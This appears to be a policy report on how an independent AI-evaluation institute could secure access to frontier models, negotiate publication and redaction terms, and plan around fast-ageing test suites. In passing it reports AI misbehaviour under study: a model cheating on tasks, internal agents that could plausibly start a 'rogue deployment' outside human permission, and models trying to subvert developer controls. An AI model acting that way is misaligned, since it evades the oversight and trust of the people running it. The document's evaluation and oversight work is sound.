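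Government testing may also reduce the time left for private evaluators. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a voluntary American scheme from June that could give the government up to 30 days with a model before its wider release. If a developer waits until after that period to let outsiders in, and is in a hurry to launch, the institute may get only a few days with the model.

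### The case for relying on goodwill

Voluntary access has a better record than the events of September suggest. One of AISI's scientists explains in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that AISI tells developers what it finds, and they try to fix it and report back. The developer gets free expert help, and the evaluator gets to know the system. Once an evaluator has kept a company's secrets, the company has a reason to share more. If the law forced the company to cooperate, it might supply only the legal minimum and send every question through its lawyers.

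The record supports some of this. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily worked with both the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in 2025, which included giving them deep access to the companies' systems. CAISI later added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, and developers supplied it with model versions that had weaker safeguards. AISI has also signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

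Private evaluators have also gained access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning, a version without safeguards, a technical guide for outside assessors and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. On the previous section's scale, this covers the two steps above the public product and a small part of the company's own records.

Trust has grown, and so has access. But AISI had been building these relationships for almost three years when it did not get access to Mythos 5.1, and the reported White House request would have applied however much the companies trusted it. A company's goodwill gives an institute little protection when the company's government steps in. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that companies would need government approval for the lists of partners who get their most capable models. A White House official replied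 that companies took part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

### Comparing the safeguards

An institute can sign agreements with several developers, as CAISI has with five. This helps if one company changes its mind, but much less if something affects all of them at once. If an institute has three agreements, and each developer has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year for reasons of its own, the chance that all three withdraw is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A 10% chance of a government order that stops all three would raise the chance of losing all access to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 11%, and a fourth agreement would hardly change that. The institute can reduce this risk by including a developer in another country.

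A contract could promise 20 working days with each new model, three months' notice before the developer ends the agreement, and permission to finish any study already under way. It should also let the institute keep its records of past tests, so that a withdrawal doesn't destroy finished work. With these terms, the institute could plan its staff's time and refuse a three-day test without seeming difficult. But a company under a government order like the one in June would have to obey it at once, whatever notice it had promised.

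Downloaded weights are the only kind of model access that a company can't switch off. In 2025, METR evaluated DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a later group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, all from Chinese developers, and it lists each evaluation as having "no company involvement". The American review of new models also applies only to closed ones, according to an Axios report cited in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). The drawback is that open models are several months behind the best closed ones. A developer can also stop publishing new weights, and the institute's models would then slowly go out of date. Access to released closed models is less secure, since the institute needs the developer's servers for every test.

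### What the laws require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the legal duties that come closest to what an evaluator needs. Companies that sign it commit to using independent outside evaluators for models that pose the most serious risks, unless, for example, a model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is longer than any of the four test periods in the table. Signatories also commit to giving a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and to publishing the criteria for choosing those evaluators. A private institute can therefore apply for access, but the company chooses which evaluators receive it, and a company can decline to sign the Code.

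The EU's AI Act, on which the Code is based, does let the European Commission demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. An institute could gain access this way if the Commission appointed its staff, though it would then be answering the Commission's questions. European bodies have had to wait for access too. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and Bloomberg reported that it still didn't have Mythos 5.1.

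Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act appears to give a private institute a right to test developers' models. SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. When they release a new frontier model, they must also say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. This creates some pressure to invite evaluators in, because a developer that used none would have to say so. The RAISE Act similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

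A planner should have a lawyer check who would appoint the auditor under Illinois' SB 315 and any other bill that might introduce outside audits. If the developer appoints the auditor, the law creates a market for audits in which the institute can compete. If a public authority does, a developer can't avoid a critical evaluator by hiring another. A right for any qualified institute to test a model on request would be stronger than either arrangement, but lawmakers would have to decide who counts as qualified and who is liable for a leak.

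### Free usage and donors' shares

An institute can come to depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and price model usage. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

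Free usage makes sense for the evaluation itself. If evaluators had to pay, a developer would be charging people to check its product, and only rich institutes could afford to. Free usage becomes a problem when the institute's other work depends on it. Suppose the example institute gets free tokens worth $6 million a year and its programmers use most of them for everyday coding. Even if the developer never mentions it, the director knows while the report is still a draft that if the developer ends the arrangement over criticism, the institute will have to find $6 million, the cost of about nine staff.

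The institute could accept free usage only for testing the donor company's own models, pay the normal price for everything else, and publish the value of what it receives. METR's disclosure lets readers take the relationship into account, but it doesn't remove the dependence. There is no evidence that free tokens have changed any of METR's findings.

Shareholdings create a similar problem on a larger scale. Microsoft's security testers spent several weeks attacking a version of GPT-5 before its release. miclchen notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so it is not an independent third party. The testers' work may have been excellent, but readers would want an independent party to confirm it.

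A donor's shares are harder for readers to see. If the example institute's donor gives $100 million a year and owns $2 billion of shares in a developer, a report that lowers the share price by 5% costs the donor $100 million, as much as the donor gives in a year. The donor may never interfere, but the staff can work out the loss too. A critical report on a rival company would also raise suspicion, because the donor might gain from it. A fall in the share price could also leave the donor unable to keep funding the institute when the developer is in trouble and the institute's work matters most.

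A donor can deal with much of this at the start by selling the shares or by paying several years of funding into a trust that doesn't hold them. Publishing the holdings and keeping the donor out of decisions about which models to study would also help, though neither removes the financial interest. A donor with a large holding should expect questions like those British MPs have raised about the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder whose chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior role at Anthropic. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government what would stop commercially valuable information from being passed on, and whether a conflict could ever be too great to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

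### Two shocks to the ten projects

Each of the ten listed projects has 15 people and $10 million a year, so the institute can calculate the effect of losing access. Suppose it has all five of the agreements it needs, spread across three developers. Developer A provides the raw reasoning text and the unreleased model for the cyberattack project. Developer B provides internal activity and training data, and developer C provides records and staff.

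Suppose first that developer A withdraws and closes the institute's customer account. The two projects that depend on developer A stop. The team measuring how often a new model writes that it suspects it is being tested could ask developer B for reasoning text and start again. The cyberattack team couldn't, because its project is tied to one unreleased model. The comparison of released models can continue without developer A's products. In total, eight projects continue, with 120 people. If all five of the institute's agreements had been with developer A, only five projects would continue.

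In the second shock all three developers withdraw. What happens next depends on whether they still accept the institute as an ordinary customer.

| Shock | Projects that continue | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three developers withdraws | 8 | 120 | $80 million |
| All withdraw but still sell ordinary access | 5 | 75 | $50 million |
| All withdraw and close customer accounts | 4 | 60 | $40 million |

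The worst case hits evaluation hardest, leaving it only the project on removing an open model's refusals.

The institute can afford a short interruption. The five projects that need agreements cost $50 million a year, so if their staff were idle for 17 days, the institute would waste about $2.3 million. It would lose more if a developer released a model during those 17 days, because nobody could then test it in time to influence the release.

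The institute can prepare by giving each vulnerable project a second version that runs on open models, like the one already described for unwritten awareness of tests. The cyberattack team could attack the same simulated network with the best open-weight model, and the researchers who study flattery could use a model with published training data. The comparison of released models and the study of written suspicion could both continue with open models alone. Nine of the ten teams would then still have useful work if the institute lost all access to closed models, although five of them would be answering a different question from the one they started with. The tenth team studies whether a developer's staff review the work of its AI agents, which the team cannot learn from an open model.

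## Agreeing what may be published

Staff on the example institute's five projects that need a developer's agreement would read raw reasoning, record internal activity or look through company records. A competitor would pay well for much of this information, so in return for access the developer wants some control over what the institute publishes. But the information the developer wants to keep secret is often also evidence the institute needs. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information a company treats as crucial intellectual property can also matter for assessing a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions (removals of information from a report before it is published).

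Evaluators accepted very different terms in 2026. METR worked under several different sets of terms, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations at once.

### METR's agreements for GPT-5.6 Sol and the Frontier Risk Report

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors. Assessors must submit any publication to OpenAI and wait for written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. If OpenAI has not released a model by the planned publication date, the model, its outputs and any work the assessor produced by using it are confidential. The definition includes "versions and snapshots" of models, so it seems to cover results from a version without safeguards even after the ordinary version goes on sale. The terms of the contract are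 also confidential.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. They had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential information and not interfere with the conclusions. METR didn't change its conclusions or soften its tone because of the review. Its post reported that it had caught the model cheating on tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this in a footnote and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The informal understanding worked this time, but an institute couldn't enforce such an understanding if the people who made it left the company.

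METR had already obtained better terms for a broader exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

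METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies could remove or disguise their own non-public information. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

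The weak point was that any company could leave without the public knowing, as long as it had not yet approved any disclosures. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading bad private reports, readers would have seen tolerable results for four companies and had no way of finding out about the other two. METR offered this exit because its work depends on good relations with developers. It also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A good editor might cut the same claims, but readers would be more comfortable with the cuts if the editor had no reason to please the companies.

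### The acceleration study at Anthropic

METR received more information in a later study at Anthropic, and the developer had more to remove. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR published the results on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

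The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of test scores and includes models that Anthropic had not released. METR estimates that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the same figures. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

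Press accounts give other ranges because METR published several answers to slightly different questions. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty in the growth of the scores. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This second range is a judgement, although the newsletter thezvi labels it a confidence interval. Bot Mutiny also reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9, which is how far the estimate moved when METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways.

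The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low. The estimate depends heavily on the earlier growth rate. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, so progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9. If the earlier rate was really 13.6 points, the factor is only 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic supplied more information.

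METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but it states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the public version lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's summary lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items.

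Anthropic also influenced the study before anyone wrote the report. It withheld a small amount of data it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding, but readers didn't get an answer.

Readers can still see from the table which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, and from the range of 1.1 to 2.9 how much METR's choices mattered. The acceleration itself is harder to check. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom thezvi quotes, points out that it appears only when the unreleased models are included. If Anthropic releases those models, other evaluators can run them on public tests and see whether the scores are as high as METR was told. Outsiders cannot repeat METR's work on the bottlenecks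 or on AI's share of the speed-up, which matter most for predicting what happens next.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some support, since he has seen the evidence, but it is weaker than an admission against the company's interest would be. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome news of rapid progress.

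The study also let METR compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just under 2 and considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

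The public sentence was consistent with the company's central estimate, but readers could easily have concluded from it that the figure was well below 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

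METR has criticised Anthropic under confidentiality terms before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discloses that METR's staff had read five passages missing from the public version. Confidentiality terms can therefore keep an evaluator's evidence from readers without changing the evaluator's conclusion.

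### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

In September Anthropic said it would bring in embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside a developer under agreed terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its terms with METR in October. NDTV reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This agreement is separate from the acceleration study.

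Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is now at this tier, even though it has tested models for several developers, so a new organisation like the example institute should expect to start there too.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that, depending on their task, assessors could receive checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk with researchers.

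The four agreements differ a good deal. Apollo has the longest stay, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish what it learns.

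Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

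Under Apollo's publication terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects what readers can assess. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that.

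Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule may well lead a worried employee to keep quiet. The newsletter thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

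Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what is investigated. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that he had asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised so much more, and that nobody had a good answer.

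OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

The critics are right about the pledge, as Transluce's own description confirms, but the agreements are useful for research. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics thezvi quotes, called them reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

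The table compares the four arrangements. The last column draws mainly on the terms that Apollo and Transluce disclosed.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Frontier Risk Report | Anthropic acceleration study | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors see | Raw reasoning, a version without safeguards, answers to a questionnaire | Internal models, raw reasoning and confidential data from four companies | Internal test scores, compute data, about 15 interviews | Selected models and records, some staff |
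| Company approval of the text | Required | None | None, apart from redactions | None, apart from redactions |
| What the company can remove | Anything based on non-public information, including conclusions | Its own non-public information | Any non-public information | Confidential information; for Transluce, all results on internal-only models |
| Disclosure of removals | No right described | Yes, where METR judged them highly relevant | Yes, and whether findings depend on them | Yes, and how they affect conclusions |
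| How the company can stop or limit the work | Block publication | Leave silently before approving disclosures | Withhold data or drop a question, as Anthropic did | Refuse requests for more access |

### The developers' reasons for secrecy

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that a detailed account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. If Anthropic has found a training method that halves the cost of some improvement, publishing it would help every competitor, including those that take less care.

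Developers also have to worry about theft. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its API keys and used a large amount of credit on public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. But METR is one of the most experienced evaluators, and a new institute would probably have weaker defences.

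The case against secrecy holds even if the companies mean well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Accountants can audit a company in private because their profession agrees on how to do it, but AI evaluators can't reach that kind of agreement if each asks the others to trust a private judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

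An institute can often satisfy both sides by publishing the size of an effect but not how the company achieved it. Readers who want to judge the risk need to know, for example, that research has become twice as fast, but they mostly don't need to know the method. This doesn't always work, because telling competitors that an approach gave a large improvement shows them it is worth trying. The problem with Anthropic's redactions is that the company alone decided which details were dangerous, and those details were also commercially valuable to it.

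### How biologists handle confidentiality

Biologists don't publish everything either, although Janelia sends its fly lines and plasmids to thousands of laboratories. Drug companies pay for many studies, and their contracts can let them control whether the results are published. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper versions of a thyroid drug worked as well as Synthroid, whose manufacturer had funded her research. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish. She withdrew the paper shortly before a journal was due to print it in January 1995, and it did not appear until 1997.

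Many universities now refuse to give a sponsor a veto over publication. They accept a delay, typically of a month or two, so that the sponsor can remove its own confidential information or apply for a patent. Laws and journal rules also require companies to register most drug trials before they start. This public record makes it much harder for a company to abandon a trial unnoticed.

Privacy is another reason to limit publication. In 2008 geneticists showed that they could use summary statistics about study participants' DNA to tell whether a particular person had taken part. The US National Institutes of Health then moved these statistics from open websites to a system where scientists had to apply for access. Other researchers who accepted the conditions could still check the results.

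Biologists have also dealt with findings that could be misused. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board recommended that the journals leave out details that would let others repeat the work. After seeing revised papers and hearing more about the benefits and risks, the board changed its advice, and the journals published both papers in full in 2012. The argument was much like McCandlish's, but the board had no product to sell. An AI institute has no equivalent body, so it has to build as much of that protection as it can into its contracts.

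### Clauses to ask for

Most of what the example institute should ask for has some precedent. A lawyer would have to turn the following into proper contract language.

| Clause | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| The developer has no right to approve conclusions | Frontier Risk Report; Anthropic's October terms with METR |
| The developer may redact only listed kinds of secret, and never because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo's agreement with OpenAI |
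| The institute may disclose each redaction and its effect on the conclusions | METR's acceleration study |
| The institute may publish the terms and the requests that the developer refused | Transluce's agreement with OpenAI |
| Both sides announce the study before it starts, and the institute may disclose a withdrawal | Registration of drug trials |
| The developer has a fixed period to object, after which the institute may publish | University contracts with drug companies |
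| A reader whom neither side controls sees the complete report | Only in part: OpenAI's board committee will read Transluce's |
| Employees may speak to the institute without prior approval | None in the four arrangements |

The institute should insist above all on the right to disclose redactions. Disclosure does little harm to an honest developer, and without it readers may mistake a censored report for a complete one. But the right is useful only if the institute is willing to use it. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and a new institute with fewer allies would feel that pressure more strongly. Including a table of redactions in every report would help, because disclosure would then be automatic and nobody would have to decide whether to complain.

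The fixed period matters most for tests of unreleased models. Without a deadline, the developer may not give permission until after the release that the report was meant to inform. Ten working days would be enough for a company that has assigned someone to the task. The contract should also let the institute publish finished work if its access ends, since it can lose access for reasons unrelated to the report, as the UK's AI Security Institute found in the autumn.

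The independent reader is harder to arrange. A board committee is better placed than a product team to read a critical report fairly, but it is still part of the organisation being examined. A government body might be suitable if it could keep the report confidential. Otherwise, the two sides could agree on a few scientists who sign the same NDA, read the full report and publish a statement on whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

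Confidentiality is also likely to affect hiring. Scientists build careers on published work, and half of the example institute's staff would be on projects where a developer can keep some results from being published. The institute could rotate people between confidential and open projects, but someone who has seen one company's training methods can't easily forget them when advising another. A rotation therefore needs to include a period when the person works only on open models.

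### When the developer redacts the main result

Suppose the example institute's cyberattack team tests an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. The model completes 12 of 20 simulated attacks, while its predecessor completed four. The team concludes that the developer should not release the model until it has better filters. The developer redacts both scores and the description of how the model broke in, because it thinks they would help attackers and competitors.

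Under terms like those for GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer could block the conclusion too, since it depends on non-public information. Under the Frontier Risk Report's terms, the developer could withdraw before approving any disclosures, and the public would never know the test had taken place. Transluce's terms would prevent publication while the model was internal-only, though a board committee would read the full report. Only terms like those of the acceleration study would let the institute publish its conclusion and state that the main evidence was missing.

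Even that would give readers very little information. "Substantially better at cyberattacks" could mean an improvement from four successes to six, which might easily be luck. The actual improvement is from 20% to 60%, a difference of 40 percentage points with a standard error of about 14 points. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, but readers can't work this out without the scores.

The institute can avoid much of the problem by agreeing on reporting bands with the developer before the test starts. For example, the contract might require the institute to publish the number of attempts and whether the success rate was below 25%, between 25% and 50%, or above 50%. The report could then state that the older model was in the lowest band and the new one in the highest, with 20 attempts each. Attackers would learn almost nothing from this. The developer couldn't object that the result was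 embarrassing, because it accepted the bands before anyone knew the result. The institute could also run the same attacks on an open-weight model and publish everything about those runs, so that other researchers could judge whether the test was good.

A developer might refuse to let the team publish even the bands. The results of a $10 million project would then go to the developer alone. The work might still prevent harm if the developer fixed what the team found. But the donor would in effect be paying for a private company's security testing, which the company could afford itself.

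## Setting research terms when models change within months

An institute must decide how long to fund each piece of work before reviewing it. Janelia's planners thought in periods of five to 15 years and gave good reasons for this.

### Janelia's timetable

HHMI decided to build Janelia in 2001, chose the first two research areas in 2004 and opened the campus in 2006. Weir reports in *Janelia Farm staffing up* that the first group leaders got six-year appointments and the fellows, who ran smaller groups, got five-year ones. Rubin told Weir that it might take five years to know whether a project was going in the right direction and ten to know whether it had accomplished anything, whereas a typical grant requires results in three to five years.

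By 2019 Janelia gave a scientist starting a first group five years, and another five after a successful review. Rubin and O'Shea explain that scientists can then compete to take HHMI's support with them to another institution. Those who fail the ten-year review get two years of transitional funding, worth about $1.5 million. Senior group leaders have seven-year terms, renewable once.

In the same year Janelia introduced a 15-year term for each research area, and planned to run three areas at a time, starting a new one every five years. Rubin and O'Shea reasoned that if Janelia succeeded in an area, other funders would move in and the campus could leave. If it had made no breakthrough after a reasonable time, it should probably give up. They doubted that anyone could recognise the right moment to leave, so they fixed the date in advance. They had also seen that unless managers pushed back,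 scientists slowly drifted towards protecting successful programmes and building individual reputations. Fifteen years seemed about right to them, given what the two original areas had achieved in 12.

In June 2026, Janelia decided to close two programmes and phase out work on rodents (McMurray, 2026, *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*). One programme, on how the brain produces cognition, was seven years into its term, and the other, on the physiology of cells, was four years in. Janelia will instead image the whole brain of Danionella, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult, and develop an AI tool to help scientists interpret the data. Scientists identified the species they now favour as a separate one only in 2021 (WNYC, *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science*). Janelia's leaders expect the number of scientists working on the fish to grow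 from about 10 to 100 or more (UPR, 2026, *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science*).

Six to eight rodent laboratories have to close. Their leaders have roughly three years to finish and find new jobs, and each will get an extra $1 million in transition funding. Rubin called the investigators in both programmes first-rate but said that other institutions would do the work if Janelia didn't. One group leader told McMurray that four or five years was enough time to set up the experiments but not to turn them into papers. Janelia's rules had also barred the group leaders from the outside grants that would now help them get university jobs.

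Biology campuses also change course, and a 15-year promise lasts only as long as the funder prefers it to the alternatives. But even a change that the scientists considered abrupt gives them three years to leave. If the time horizon of AI models kept doubling every four months, it would grow 512-fold in three years. That extrapolation is too long to rely on, but an evaluation team that took three years to wind down a project would spend most of that time using an obsolete test.

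### How long a test suite stays useful

METR's test suite has the best-documented history of ageing. METR finds out how long each task takes a skilled human, runs a model on the task several times, and fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. For example, a model with h = 4 hours and β = 1 should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. Once the model passes most of the longest tasks, the results no longer put a clear upper limit on h. Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so high that evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish between them.

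A planner can estimate how soon this will happen. Suppose the best model's horizon is H today and doubles every d months. After L months it will be H × 2^(L/d). Setting that equal to Hmax, the longest task length the suite measures well, and solving for L gives the suite's useful life:

L = d × log2(Hmax/H)

With H = 1 hour, Hmax = 16 hours and d = 4 months, the horizon must double four times to reach the limit, so L is 16 months. The table gives L for other values, keeping H at 1 hour.

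| Doubling time | Hmax = 8 hours | Hmax = 16 hours | Hmax = 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 16 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | 21 months | 28 months | 35 months |

Doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps the suite useful for only one more doubling time, which is three or four months at the faster rates in the table. Timing human experts on a 32-hour task costs at least twice as much as timing them on a 16-hour one.

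METR's records allow a rough check of the formula. METR (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR added that model on 4 April 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, when it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. The horizon therefore went from one hour to the 16-hour limit in about 13 months. With a four-month doubling time, the formula gives 16 months. In its January analysis, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which gives about 17 months, and 89 days for models since 2024, which gives about 12.

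The match is good enough for planning, but the check has limits. METR had expanded the suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The dates are when METR added each model to its page, and it tests some models long after their release. The main limit is that d comes from the same measurements as the two horizons, so the check shows only that growth was fairly regular. If AI speeds up its own development, as METR's study at Anthropic suggests it may be doing, d will shrink and so will L.

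### The measurements blurred before the limit

A suite becomes less reliable before it reaches Hmax. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, well below the limit. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's abilities ended.

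In March, METR (2026) published an analysis of how much such estimates depend on the analyst's choices. METR had just corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth. When it left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few research-engineering tasks accounted for nearly all of that difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

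When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. The real model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and those failures made the fitted curve slope more gently. A gentler curve stays higher on long tasks, where there was little data to pull it down. METR's alternative methods mostly gave lower horizons for recent models, though still within the wide confidence intervals.

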